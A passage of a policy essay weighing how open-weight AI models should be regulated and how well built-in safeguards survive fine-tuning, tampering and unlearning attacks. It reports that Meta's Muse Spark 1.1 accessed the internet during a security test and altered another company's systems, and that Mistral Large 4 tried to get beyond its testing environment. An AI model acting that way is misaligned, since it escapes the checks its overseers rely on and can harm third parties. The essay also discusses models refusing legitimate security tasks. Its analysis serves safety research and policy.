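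Users whom nobody can see are a more serious difficulty. A law on uses depends on the authorities being able to find users and on somebody being able to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a closed provider can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which is far easier than having a model judge each request as it arrives. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. None of this reaches somebody who runs published weights on a private machine, because nobody could set conditions on that person's use after the weights were published.

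Once a model's weights are published, potential victims depend on obstacles between the model's output and the harm. A phishing email still has to get past a mail filter, and a would-be poisoner still needs materials. A fake nude of a classmate meets no obstacle until somebody shares it. The argument from use is therefore convincing where such an obstacle exists and somebody maintains it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and they think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This safety rule would affect open models, so they support less of the hands-off position than their title suggests.

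### Rules that stop at the border

Other opponents of regulation expect it to fail. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this argument in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), published on 12 July, four days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly more capable than GLM-5.2. If China did not ban the same model, he argued, criminals could still get it very easily, while Americans who would have used it for good would lose it. He thought that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and that the world was not close to one. He added that keeping weights private hadn't kept capabilities private either, since users of the chat service Discord had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos during its most limited private testing.

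The argument depends on the assumptions that some capable developer will always publish its model's weights, that copies cross borders freely, and that people who mean harm ignore the law. The last two are hard to dispute. The first is about what a small number of companies will decide, and governments can influence those decisions.

So far Lambert's forecast has not come true. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration's new voluntary safety review exempted American open-weight models. But Amodei understood the plan to include open models once they came near the frontier, and it was hard for outsiders to tell which account was right because the White House did not plan to publish the framework. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials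 had stopped short of restricting Chinese models and were considering only whether to make companies disclose which ones they use.

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University responded to the exemption in Tech Policy Press with the fullest reply to the futility argument. He used the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had accessed the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in a rule that would excuse Meta from the tests because it had decided to publish the weights.

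He then argues that enforcement is less hopeless than it sounds. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people disobey. A dangerous model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards.

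The comparison with guns doesn't help MacCarthy much, because somebody has to manufacture each gun and carry it across a border. Copyright is a closer comparison, and its enforcement has a mixed record. Illegal copies remain easy to find, though no large company would build a product on them. His point about hosts holds only for models too large to run on a laptop, and it has little force against a criminal group that can rent servers abroad. He accepts that offshore facilities are the real gap and wants to close it through cooperation with China.

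His main proposal is that the United States make compliance with its safety protocols a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. Chinese developers would then have a reason to comply, and Washington would have something to bargain with in the AI safety talks due to begin in September. He thinks exempting open models would give up that leverage.

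Leverage over Chinese developers depends on what they gain from American users. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) observes that open-weight models generate no revenue stream to embargo. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service but says it runs its Chinese models only through American providers. Alibaba presumably values having such customers depend on its technology, and Chinese developers also sell access to models on their own servers. Exclusion would therefore hurt them, but probably less than it would hurt a company that relies on subscriptions.

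Amodei accepts more of Lambert's argument than their public quarrel suggests. In his July reply, published by Anthropic, he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for risks from hacking and biology and for alignment problems, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. But he grants that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Lambert and Amodei agree that one country can't solve the problem alone, but differ over how likely an international agreement is and what to do in the meantime.

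In the meantime, Amodei would rely on controlling chips, which customs officers can stop more easily than files. He argues that China can't train more powerful models than America's without American chips, so tighter controls would also hold back models that American law doesn't reach. Stout calls the chip controls expensive speed bumps that push Chinese companies to develop substitutes. Both could be right for different periods, since the controls could slow Chinese companies until they have substitutes. But a delay of, say, two years is useful only if the government acts during that time.

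In October China proposed export rules that weaken the assumption that somebody will always publish open-weight models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that developers might need approval to transfer their most advanced models abroad. The proposed thresholds include 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion weights, and a place among the world's ten best models on certain rankings. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. The draft shows a government preparing to restrict releases that Lambert regarded as unstoppable, but it is about control of technology and doesn't show that China would join a safety-testing scheme.

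A rule has the most effect before a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. An American ban on using Chinese models does not reach most of the people whose use of them is a concern. An American requirement to test models before release would bind American developers, who in mid-2026 were not publishing the strongest open models. It would prevent little misuse at first, and its main value might be that other countries could copy or join it.

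### Who gains from safety rules

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of attempting this by frightening the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the dispute that followed in August. Sacks warned of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that America would fall behind because China would not adopt the same constraints.

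The charge of regulatory capture is older than this dispute. When Anthropic raised the alarm about an AI-powered cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", as Fortune recounts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a start-up of ten people couldn't staff a compliance department, so businesses that had relied on open models would end up buying access from a company such as Anthropic. Howard's version, which doesn't depend on anybody's bad faith, is that a licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, so companies would have every reason to try to control the board.

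Anthropic's main defence is that its proposed rules would not cover a ten-person start-up. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that also have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending.

Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish summaries and engage an independent evaluator. The framework offers lawmakers enforcement options, including fines, a stop on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could restrict the agency to acting on listed violations or require it to go to court first.

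Amodei added in an August post on X that testing the leading models more strictly than those behind them would help challengers catch up. He thinks AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models need more computing power. In his view, open weights help somewhat but also shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

The exemptions answer the Washington Examiner's complaint about start-ups. A better complaint is that one of the framework's options would stop more open models than closed ones, which would be good for Anthropic's business. Under that option, the agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed provider can pass that test by monitoring its users and checking who they are, which a developer that releases the weights of an equally capable model can't do. Amodei also wants the government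 to be able to block or reverse unsafe releases, but nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Stopping more open models might still be the right result, since a closed provider can do more to contain misuse.

The exemptions also weaken safety. A developer that gives its models away may earn far less than $500 million, so a fairly small company could publish a dangerous model and remain outside the framework. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. That would close the gap, but small developers would then face the costs their defenders worry about, so it is hard to see a threshold that would satisfy everyone.

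Capture could also occur at the testing stage. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that Amodei supports a body like FINRA, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. A tester that depends on the industry has a reason to go easy on its largest members. In its framework, Anthropic recognises a related danger, that developers will shop around for the most generous evaluator. It suggests pooling funding and having an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Whether capture happens depends more on these details than on general statements for or against regulation.

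Kahn replies to Sacks that companies in regulated industries still compete. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though chains probably cope with the rules more easily than family businesses. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks regulation ends competition, but it is less reassuring about an industry in which only a handful of companies can afford to train the best models.

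Anthropic's motives don't settle whether its claims are true. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, finds commercial interests on every side. Open models threaten the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips, and academics, Artzi included, need open models for their research. If having an interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject almost everyone's claims. Whether a rule would enrich Anthropic or cost Nvidia money doesn't determine whether it is justified or useful.

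A company's motive matters when outsiders have to take its word. Lambert complains that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation while sharing minimal technical evidence. Anthropic's interest in the matter is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but not to doubt Kimi K3's hacking scores, which two government institutes measured. Simple self-interest also doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Amodei publicly opposed a ban that he said would have protected American AI companies from competition.

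### Competition, control and the July letter

The 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* makes the best-known case for judging openness on grounds other than safety. It is dated 24 July, eight days after Kimi K3 launched. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the shock of that launch set off the campaign.

The letter was first published with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and called the letter's support for distillation its one surprise. Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI had joined by the time Microsoft closed the list, but Anthropic had not.

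Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower costs. They also argue that customers can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. They end by asking policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

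On distillation, the signatories ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful copying of closed models, rather than sweeping restrictions on a technique that developers widely use. Amodei agrees with them about the remedies. The White House accused Moonshot of evading detection while it extracted answers from Anthropic's model, and of using export-controlled chips through Thailand. Stout argues that both accusations would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept the resulting model private. Stout would make the owner of the copied model responsible for catching such extraction, since the owner can see the accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Anthropic has reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that owners can detect extraction but may do so late.

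Stout also treats the complaint that China gives models away to damage American companies as a trade dispute with known tests. A government that alleges dumping has to show underpricing and injury. A company that sells below cost to drive out rivals also needs a way to recover its losses later, which is hard to imagine for a laboratory that has given its weights to everybody.

The argument about control has some weight for countries that depend on foreign suppliers. Kahn mentions that Britain's government was studying the damage Britain would suffer without access to the best American models, partly because the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A country that already holds a capable model's weights can't lose them that way, although it can still lose access to the next version.

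Any sensible rule would take these benefits into account, but they don't show that regulators should ignore safety, and the signatories don't quite claim that they should. They concede that modified versions of open models are difficult to trace or reverse, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. But they reject only prohibition and premature restrictions, so a company could sign the letter and also support testing before release.

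The economic argument is also strongest for models that pose the least danger. Microsoft and its co-signatories say open weights let organisations keep the most powerful models for the hardest problems and run "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". If so, a rule that covered only the most capable models would preserve most of the everyday benefits. It would still affect defenders who need models as good as the attackers'.

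Even a proposal based on competition can let safety decide which open models are released. A Manhattan Institute proposal, whose stated aim is more open releases, would protect the leading American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

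### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten for waiting to regulate open models, because people hate to prepare for disasters and love to react to them. In his view, campaigners who ask for precautions beforehand use up a great deal of influence and usually fail, whereas the government will act unprompted after the first "foreshock", or smaller early disaster. Campaigners should therefore press for early action only where waiting for a foreshock would be too late. Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks campaigners can wait on crime committed with open models, because he expects the first wave of costly hacks to bring a ban, unless defenders with open models surprise him and prevent the damage.

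He extends this to biological attacks, with more hesitation. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack with anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one, and he expects that to be enough for a ban.

The advice is for campaigners with limited influence. It is no reason for a legislator to delay a testing rule that they could pass at little political risk, and Alexander himself would support otherwise good policies that happened to harm open models.

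His assumption that small harms come before large ones is reasonable for hacking. Criminals attack constantly, the damage ranges from trivial to enormous, and victims often notice, so a rise in successful attacks should be visible well before the worst one. However, a flaw in widely used software could make an early attack very large.

Biology is different because attacks are so rare. Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that AI might go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold before anybody tries one. Suppose attempts with AI occur at random, once every two years on average, and the change takes one year. The chance of no attempt in that year is about 61%, so there would probably be no warning. If AI also raised the rate to four attempts a year, the chance would fall to about 2%. Alexander bets on a rise of this kind. These numbers are invented, and nobody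 knows the real ones, but they show how much his conclusion depends on that bet.

He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough to bring about a ban on open weights. This reply has some merit, because such a ban would cover biological risks too. But the hacking would have to come first, and the reaction would have to be that broad. The first signs from 2026 are not encouraging. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the American review reportedly left out open models, and by November officials were discussing disclosure. However, the models in that break-in were closed, so his theory has not yet been properly tested.

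His historical examples support his argument less than he thinks. The two he cites, 9/11 and Covid, do show that governments react strongly after a disaster, but both were large disasters. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and produced nothing like the response to 9/11. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a better example for him, since they killed five people and led to a large effort on biological defence, but they arrived within weeks of 9/11, when the country was already on alert.

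Speed is another weak point. Amodei complains in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the latest government measures are at least a year behind the technology. The executive can move faster, as it did in June with two closed models. But with open weights, even a fast reaction comes too late for the model that caused the first disaster and for every other model published while the government waited. Modifiers can go on improving all of these models.

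Finally, a small attack can warn of a larger one only if somebody recognises it as a warning. If a person kills two people with anthrax after months of advice from an open model on a home computer, no provider has a record of the conversation. Investigators may find it if they find the computer. Otherwise the deaths will look like any other anthrax attack, and nobody will have a reason to connect them with open models.

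## The claim that safety is a technical problem for the releaser to solve

If nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers, it makes sense to limit what the model can do before anyone downloads it. This is the idea behind the engineering position. The argument has four premises:

- Some open releases add a serious risk.
- Built-in safeguards have to go in before publication, when only the releaser controls the training data and the training.
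- Such safeguards can be useful even if a determined attacker can eventually remove them.
- Anyone who is about to create a serious risk, and can reduce it at a reasonable cost, ought to do so.

It follows that the releaser should build the safeguards.

The evidence on hacking and sexual images supports the first premise for some models, but probably not for most of the 200,000 or more text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2025. The second premise is hard to dispute, because models acquire most of their core knowledge in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, and Casper and colleagues note that it is difficult to remove afterwards.

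Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, argues on dri.es that responsibility should follow control. He doesn't hold the Drupal project responsible when somebody builds a fraudulent website with its code, but he holds it responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. Similarly, he holds a model's developer responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and product builders responsible for what their products may do.

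The last premise is moral and usually goes unstated. Jeremy Howard could accept it even though he compares models to pens, because he makes an exception for negligent toolmakers, and skipping an easy precaution against serious harm is close to what negligence means. The third premise is the most open to doubt. The argument also doesn't settle whether to publish a dangerous model that nobody knows how to safeguard, even for a releaser who accepts every premise.

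Another version of the argument appeals to developers' self-interest. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warn that one misuse could "end openness altogether", so developers serious about openness should work as hard on safety as on releases. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly forecasts a ban after the first costly wave of hacks. A developer can accept this argument without believing that its own model is dangerous, as long as it believes a frightened government might act against open models in general.

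A ban threatens the whole industry, but each company pays for its own safeguards. As a hypothetical example, suppose a ban would cost each of ten releasers $1 billion, and one of them could lower the chance of a ban by one percentage point by spending $20 million. The ten companies together would gain an expected $100 million, but the one that spent the $20 million would gain only $10 million of that. A company with a large share of the open market would have more reason to pay, and one that expected to be blamed for the disaster would have even more.

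### Safeguards made for open models

EleutherAI objects to copying safeguards from closed services because refusal training and input filters are plausible protection only while people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. It wants safety work to start from the values and technical needs of people who use open models. These users expect to run a model privately and change it as they like, so a safeguard has to work unsupervised and survive ordinary fine-tuning without preventing it. EleutherAI's own first step is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. It hopes this will hold up against people with little data for retraining, but doesn't expect it to stop someone with unlimited data.

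That technique addresses only a small part of the task. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups, ranging from a model's training data to its use in the world. They leave out non-technical measures, such as usage policies, and filters that run alongside a model.

- *Training data* (three problems). Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is an open case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge and a filter may take it from both.
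- *Training that resists tampering* (three problems). A model that knows nothing about biological weapons can still answer questions about them if the user gives it a textbook to read. Some training methods prevent this, but people with the weights can undo them, and nobody has yet found one that lasts.
- *Tests under tampering* (four problems). Researchers mostly test safeguards by fine-tuning the model. An attacker could also merge it with another model, compress it or cut out some of its weights, and it isn't clear which of these a tester must try to find the worst case.
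- *Staged release* (three problems). A developer can keep part of a model on its own server while users run the rest, and watch for misuse before it publishes everything. But attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a small model, and researchers don't know how much of a large one a developer would have to hold back.
- *Tracing models after release* (three problems). An investigator who finds a harmful model will want to know where it came from. Charting the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods mostly assume one parent, although people often merge several models.

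Only the releaser can filter its own training data, train the model to resist tampering or publish it in stages. Outsiders can do much of the testing and tracing. UK AISI and CAISI did so for Kimi K3, although they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Other organizations can develop safeguards that only the releaser can apply. EleutherAI developed its filter with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and other developers can copy the method. Calling safety "a technical problem for the releaser" therefore conflates the research, which anyone with enough money can do, with applying the results to a particular model.

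### O'Brien's second thoughts on filtering

Kyle O'Brien worked on both EleutherAI's filtering study and the list of open problems. By autumn 2026, O'Brien feared that the filtering study had given too optimistic a picture. O'Brien now argues that filtering alone is not enough for open models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the filtered-out material or put it in the prompt.

The study had reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien's view of how much they matter later changed. In summer 2025 O'Brien had reasoned that an attacker with a search tool could read the dangerous documents directly and would gain little from having a model read them. This was plausible when people used models mainly as chatbots. A year later O'Brien, who can program without help, was getting far more done with Claude agents that ran experiments day and night. Someone who already has the information may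 therefore still gain a great deal from a model that can act on it.

O'Brien also thinks open developers have underinvested. They are only now putting a little effort into filtering, the simplest method, and have neglected the harder research into models that can neither learn dangerous material nor reason about it when a user supplies it. O'Brien believes that more of the known techniques won't solve the problem because the necessary science is missing. Aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve.

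O'Brien works on this problem, and people tend to think the problems they work on deserve more money. But the reassessment also counts against O'Brien's own best-known result, which makes it more credible. The charge of underinvestment is harder to check because companies may do more than they disclose.

If O'Brien is right, the third premise holds only in a weaker form. A safeguard that holds for a year is still useful if software makers fix their products in that time, but it is a poor basis for promising that open models will remain safe as they improve.

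### Reasons to skip the work

Safeguards cost the releaser money and sometimes reduce the model's performance, while most of the people they protect will never be its customers. Casper and colleagues concede that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards. The research is also a risky investment, because even a successful safeguard resists only a limited amount of tampering.

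Customers may prefer fewer safeguards. When Mistral introduced its Large 4 model in October 2026, it advertised that the model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of challenges from security competitions. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral said that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral has a good reason for presenting fewer refusals as an advantage, since defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it.

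Public rankings also reward models for not refusing tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 50 on the Cyber Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6 Astra scored 33. Astra did better on two of the index's three tests, but it declined some tasks and scored 0% on the third. An open developer that trained its model to refuse such tasks could expect its score to drop too.

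*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested how models handle security work that could serve attackers or defenders. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never.

Refusing everything isn't good design either. Claude Opus 4.8, another closed model, refused lower-risk demonstrations more often than higher-risk ones. Since anyone with the weights can remove refusals, these refusal rates probably reflect what each developer thinks its customers want more than what a skilled attacker could do.

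A careful releaser also can't rely on its competitors to take the same precautions. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to test it further. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. People who want to misuse a model will choose the least protected one that is good enough, so one careless releaser can undo the other releasers' precautions.

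This weakest-releaser problem is real but limited. If the careless developer is six months behind, the careful ones keep the newest abilities out of easy reach for that long. Safeguards can also protect people who don't want a dangerous model, such as a company whose harmless fine-tuning would otherwise make its model less safe. Safety work is therefore most useful when it is done by the developers of the most capable open models, who can also least plausibly say that somebody else has already published something just as dangerous.

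Small and academic groups have a better excuse, because many lack the means. EleutherAI says the cost of pretraining has long kept universities and non-profits from studying it, and its own study used processors donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. These groups' models are also usually weaker, so their safeguards matter less. Cost is a weaker excuse for a large company that already pays for pretraining, because EleutherAI's filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

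### Pressure in the other direction

Reputation, business customers and the fear of a ban give releasers some reason to take care, and two large releases in October 2026 suggest that this pressure has an effect. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised Mistral for publishing only a framework for moderating inputs, without further tests of what its models could do. Before publishing the weights of Large 4, Mistral had security experts and government authorities test a less restricted version. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that a Mistral executive openly acknowledged that the model had tried to get beyond its testing environment, and said the company had expected and prevented this.

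Moonshot went further by removing hacking material from the training data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot's aim is less demanding than it sounds. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot can meet its aim and keep publishing open models that are better at hacking than any earlier open one, as long as some closed model is better still. Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor at hacking, even after the filtering.

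It is also doubtful that either company acted without prompting from governments. Mistral had reportedly committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Moonshot announced its measures about a week after China proposed restricting exports of AI for writing malware and finding software flaws. It must have filtered the data before then, so the proposal can't have been the cause, but Washington had been discussing a ban on Chinese open models since July. Both cases fit the argument from self-interest, but we can't infer from them what the companies would do if governments lost interest.

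### What releasers disclose

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned curating training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned staged release, methods for tracing the model or training it to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, by tampering with it. Developers may have done safety work that they didn't document, but outsiders can't give them credit for it.

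*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey of *model cards*, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. It covered the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. Nearly all had a card and 75.2% had some safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. The safety sections often warned in general terms that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how it was tested or when its safeguards failed.

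Disclosure varied by developer, with Meta and Google tending to write more about safety than Alibaba did for Qwen. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a model card contained. Counting terms is a crude measure, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any tests. Still, the result does not suggest that users reward developers for documenting safety.

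The table compares four prominent releases.

| Release | What the developer reported | Who else tested the model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biology and hacking results after fine-tuning for misuse | SecureBio, before release |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | No hacking or safeguard results | CAISI, after release |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Hacking scores and refusal rates | Security experts and government authorities, by arrangement before release |
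| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking scores with and without the safety measures | Nobody by the time of the announcement |

OpenAI's results come closest to what an outsider needs, but Moonshot's comparison is also useful. EleutherAI had complained in 2025 that developers who filtered their data never measured precisely what the filtering achieved. Moonshot published such a measurement, though on its own benchmark.

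Mistral's main safety figure is harder to interpret. The company reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests on average across three public tests, the highest rate among open models, but this describes the model as Mistral shipped it. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) also reports Mistral's warning that the protections on its own service don't automatically carry over to copies hosted by others, who must add their own. The warning is honest, but it leaves part of the safety work to whoever runs the model, including criminals, who won't do it.

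Early testing can also miss changes from later training. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks after the preview, partly to improve its security skills. If the authorities tested the preview, they tested a slightly different model from the one the public got. The change was probably small, since the model's Cyber Index score rose only from 50 to 51.

Amazon relied partly on a licence when it released its Ergo model in December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that users may run, change and redistribute Ergo if they follow an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues think such policies are hard to enforce unless they are part of a binding licence, so Amazon's arrangement is firmer than most. But Amazon still can't see who breaks the policy on a private machine. Even when customers run Ergo on its cloud service,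 Amazon promises not to store their prompts or outputs. Companies with confidential data want that promise, but it leaves less evidence if one of them misuses the model.

EleutherAI suggests that companies say little about their training data because describing it helps competitors and invites copyright lawsuits. Casper and colleagues also criticise some major open developers for not consistently promising legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith. EleutherAI's reasons don't explain this omission, and such a promise would cost little and bring in free testing. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests of tampering, developers may be tempted to game the evaluations with superficial safeguards.

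### Law, public money and shared tools

Supporters of regulation see these weak incentives as the reason for having a law. If the harm falls on strangers and each company fears being the only careful one, a rule that binds all companies removes the disadvantage of being careful. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, and they want common standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Chae and colleagues conclude that somebody has to enforce a minimum of disclosure. Supporters of regulation can accept that safety is the releaser's technical problem and still argue that somebody must be able to make the releaser solve it.

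A law can require developers to filter data, test a modified model and publish the results, but it can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented. If O'Brien is right that the science is missing, a law that demanded robust tamper resistance would in practice ban capable open models, even if lawmakers didn't intend it to.

Opponents of regulation can reply that governments should pay for the research instead. Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, asked the US Senate's AI forum for more funding for open research, citing both innovation and safety. The July industry letter made a similar request for shared datasets and testing tools. EleutherAI's filtering study shows that public support can work, since the non-profit had help from a government institute and a British supercomputer in producing a method that companies with far more money had not published.

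The industry has also begun to share tools. Three days after the letter appeared, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam describes several contributions, including software for monitoring AI agents, a safer file format for storing models, bug-finding tools and a way to check software updates for tampering. These tools help protect the systems around a model, but none makes it harder to strip the safeguards out of the weights, which is the problem O'Brien accuses open developers of neglecting. Google and OpenAI, which both publish open-weight models, signed the letter but didn't join the alliance.

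Public funding and shared tools address the complaint that small groups lack the means, and they are probably the best way to pay for research that every developer can use. They do much less to influence a company that could apply a known safeguard but prefers not to. EleutherAI published its cheap filtering method in 2025, and more than a year later O'Brien still saw open developers only beginning to invest in filtering, though some may have adopted it quietly. If a safeguard removes an ability that customers want, free research doesn't make up for the lost sales, and a releaser that expects its rivals to keep the ability has a reason to keep it too.

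A legal requirement would deal with that reluctance, but only among developers the law can reach. Developers outside its reach can still use free tools. A Chinese company that ignores an American testing rule might still use an American or British filter, particularly if its own government began to worry about hacking.

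## What safeguards built into the weights achieve

A developer that wants to publish a safe model, by choice or because a law requires it, needs safeguards that still work on other people's computers. Refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, gives little protection because anyone who has the weights can remove it quickly and cheaply.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, so that they only seem to have changed. For example, after Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to stop refusing, it could still answer difficult science questions.

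Refusals still stop some people who use the original model, whether they run it themselves or go through a host. But Casper and colleagues note that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who meets a refusal may therefore not need to remove the safeguards themselves.

### Training against tampering

One response is to make the safeguard harder to remove. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a training method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). The developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how much of the unwanted ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that less of it returns next time. A second training goal keeps the model useful for everything else.

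TAR was an early attempt to build a safeguard specifically for published weights. EleutherAI considered using it as a comparison in its own study but decided against it because the method was expensive and delicate. By then, two other groups had tested TAR and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Many similar methods have disappointed in the same way. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack them, the best defences last for several hundred training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights shift slightly. A step may use a dozen or more examples, so the gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, but it remains. One likely reason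 is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and outsiders try different ones.

It is hard to tell which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) describes an evaluation crisis in which research groups use different attacks and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences added.

*Unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has a similar record. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. Researchers have undone the effects of leading methods with very little further training, on text unrelated to the danger. Newer work on mathematical guarantees is promising, according to the framework, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in one of the largest models.

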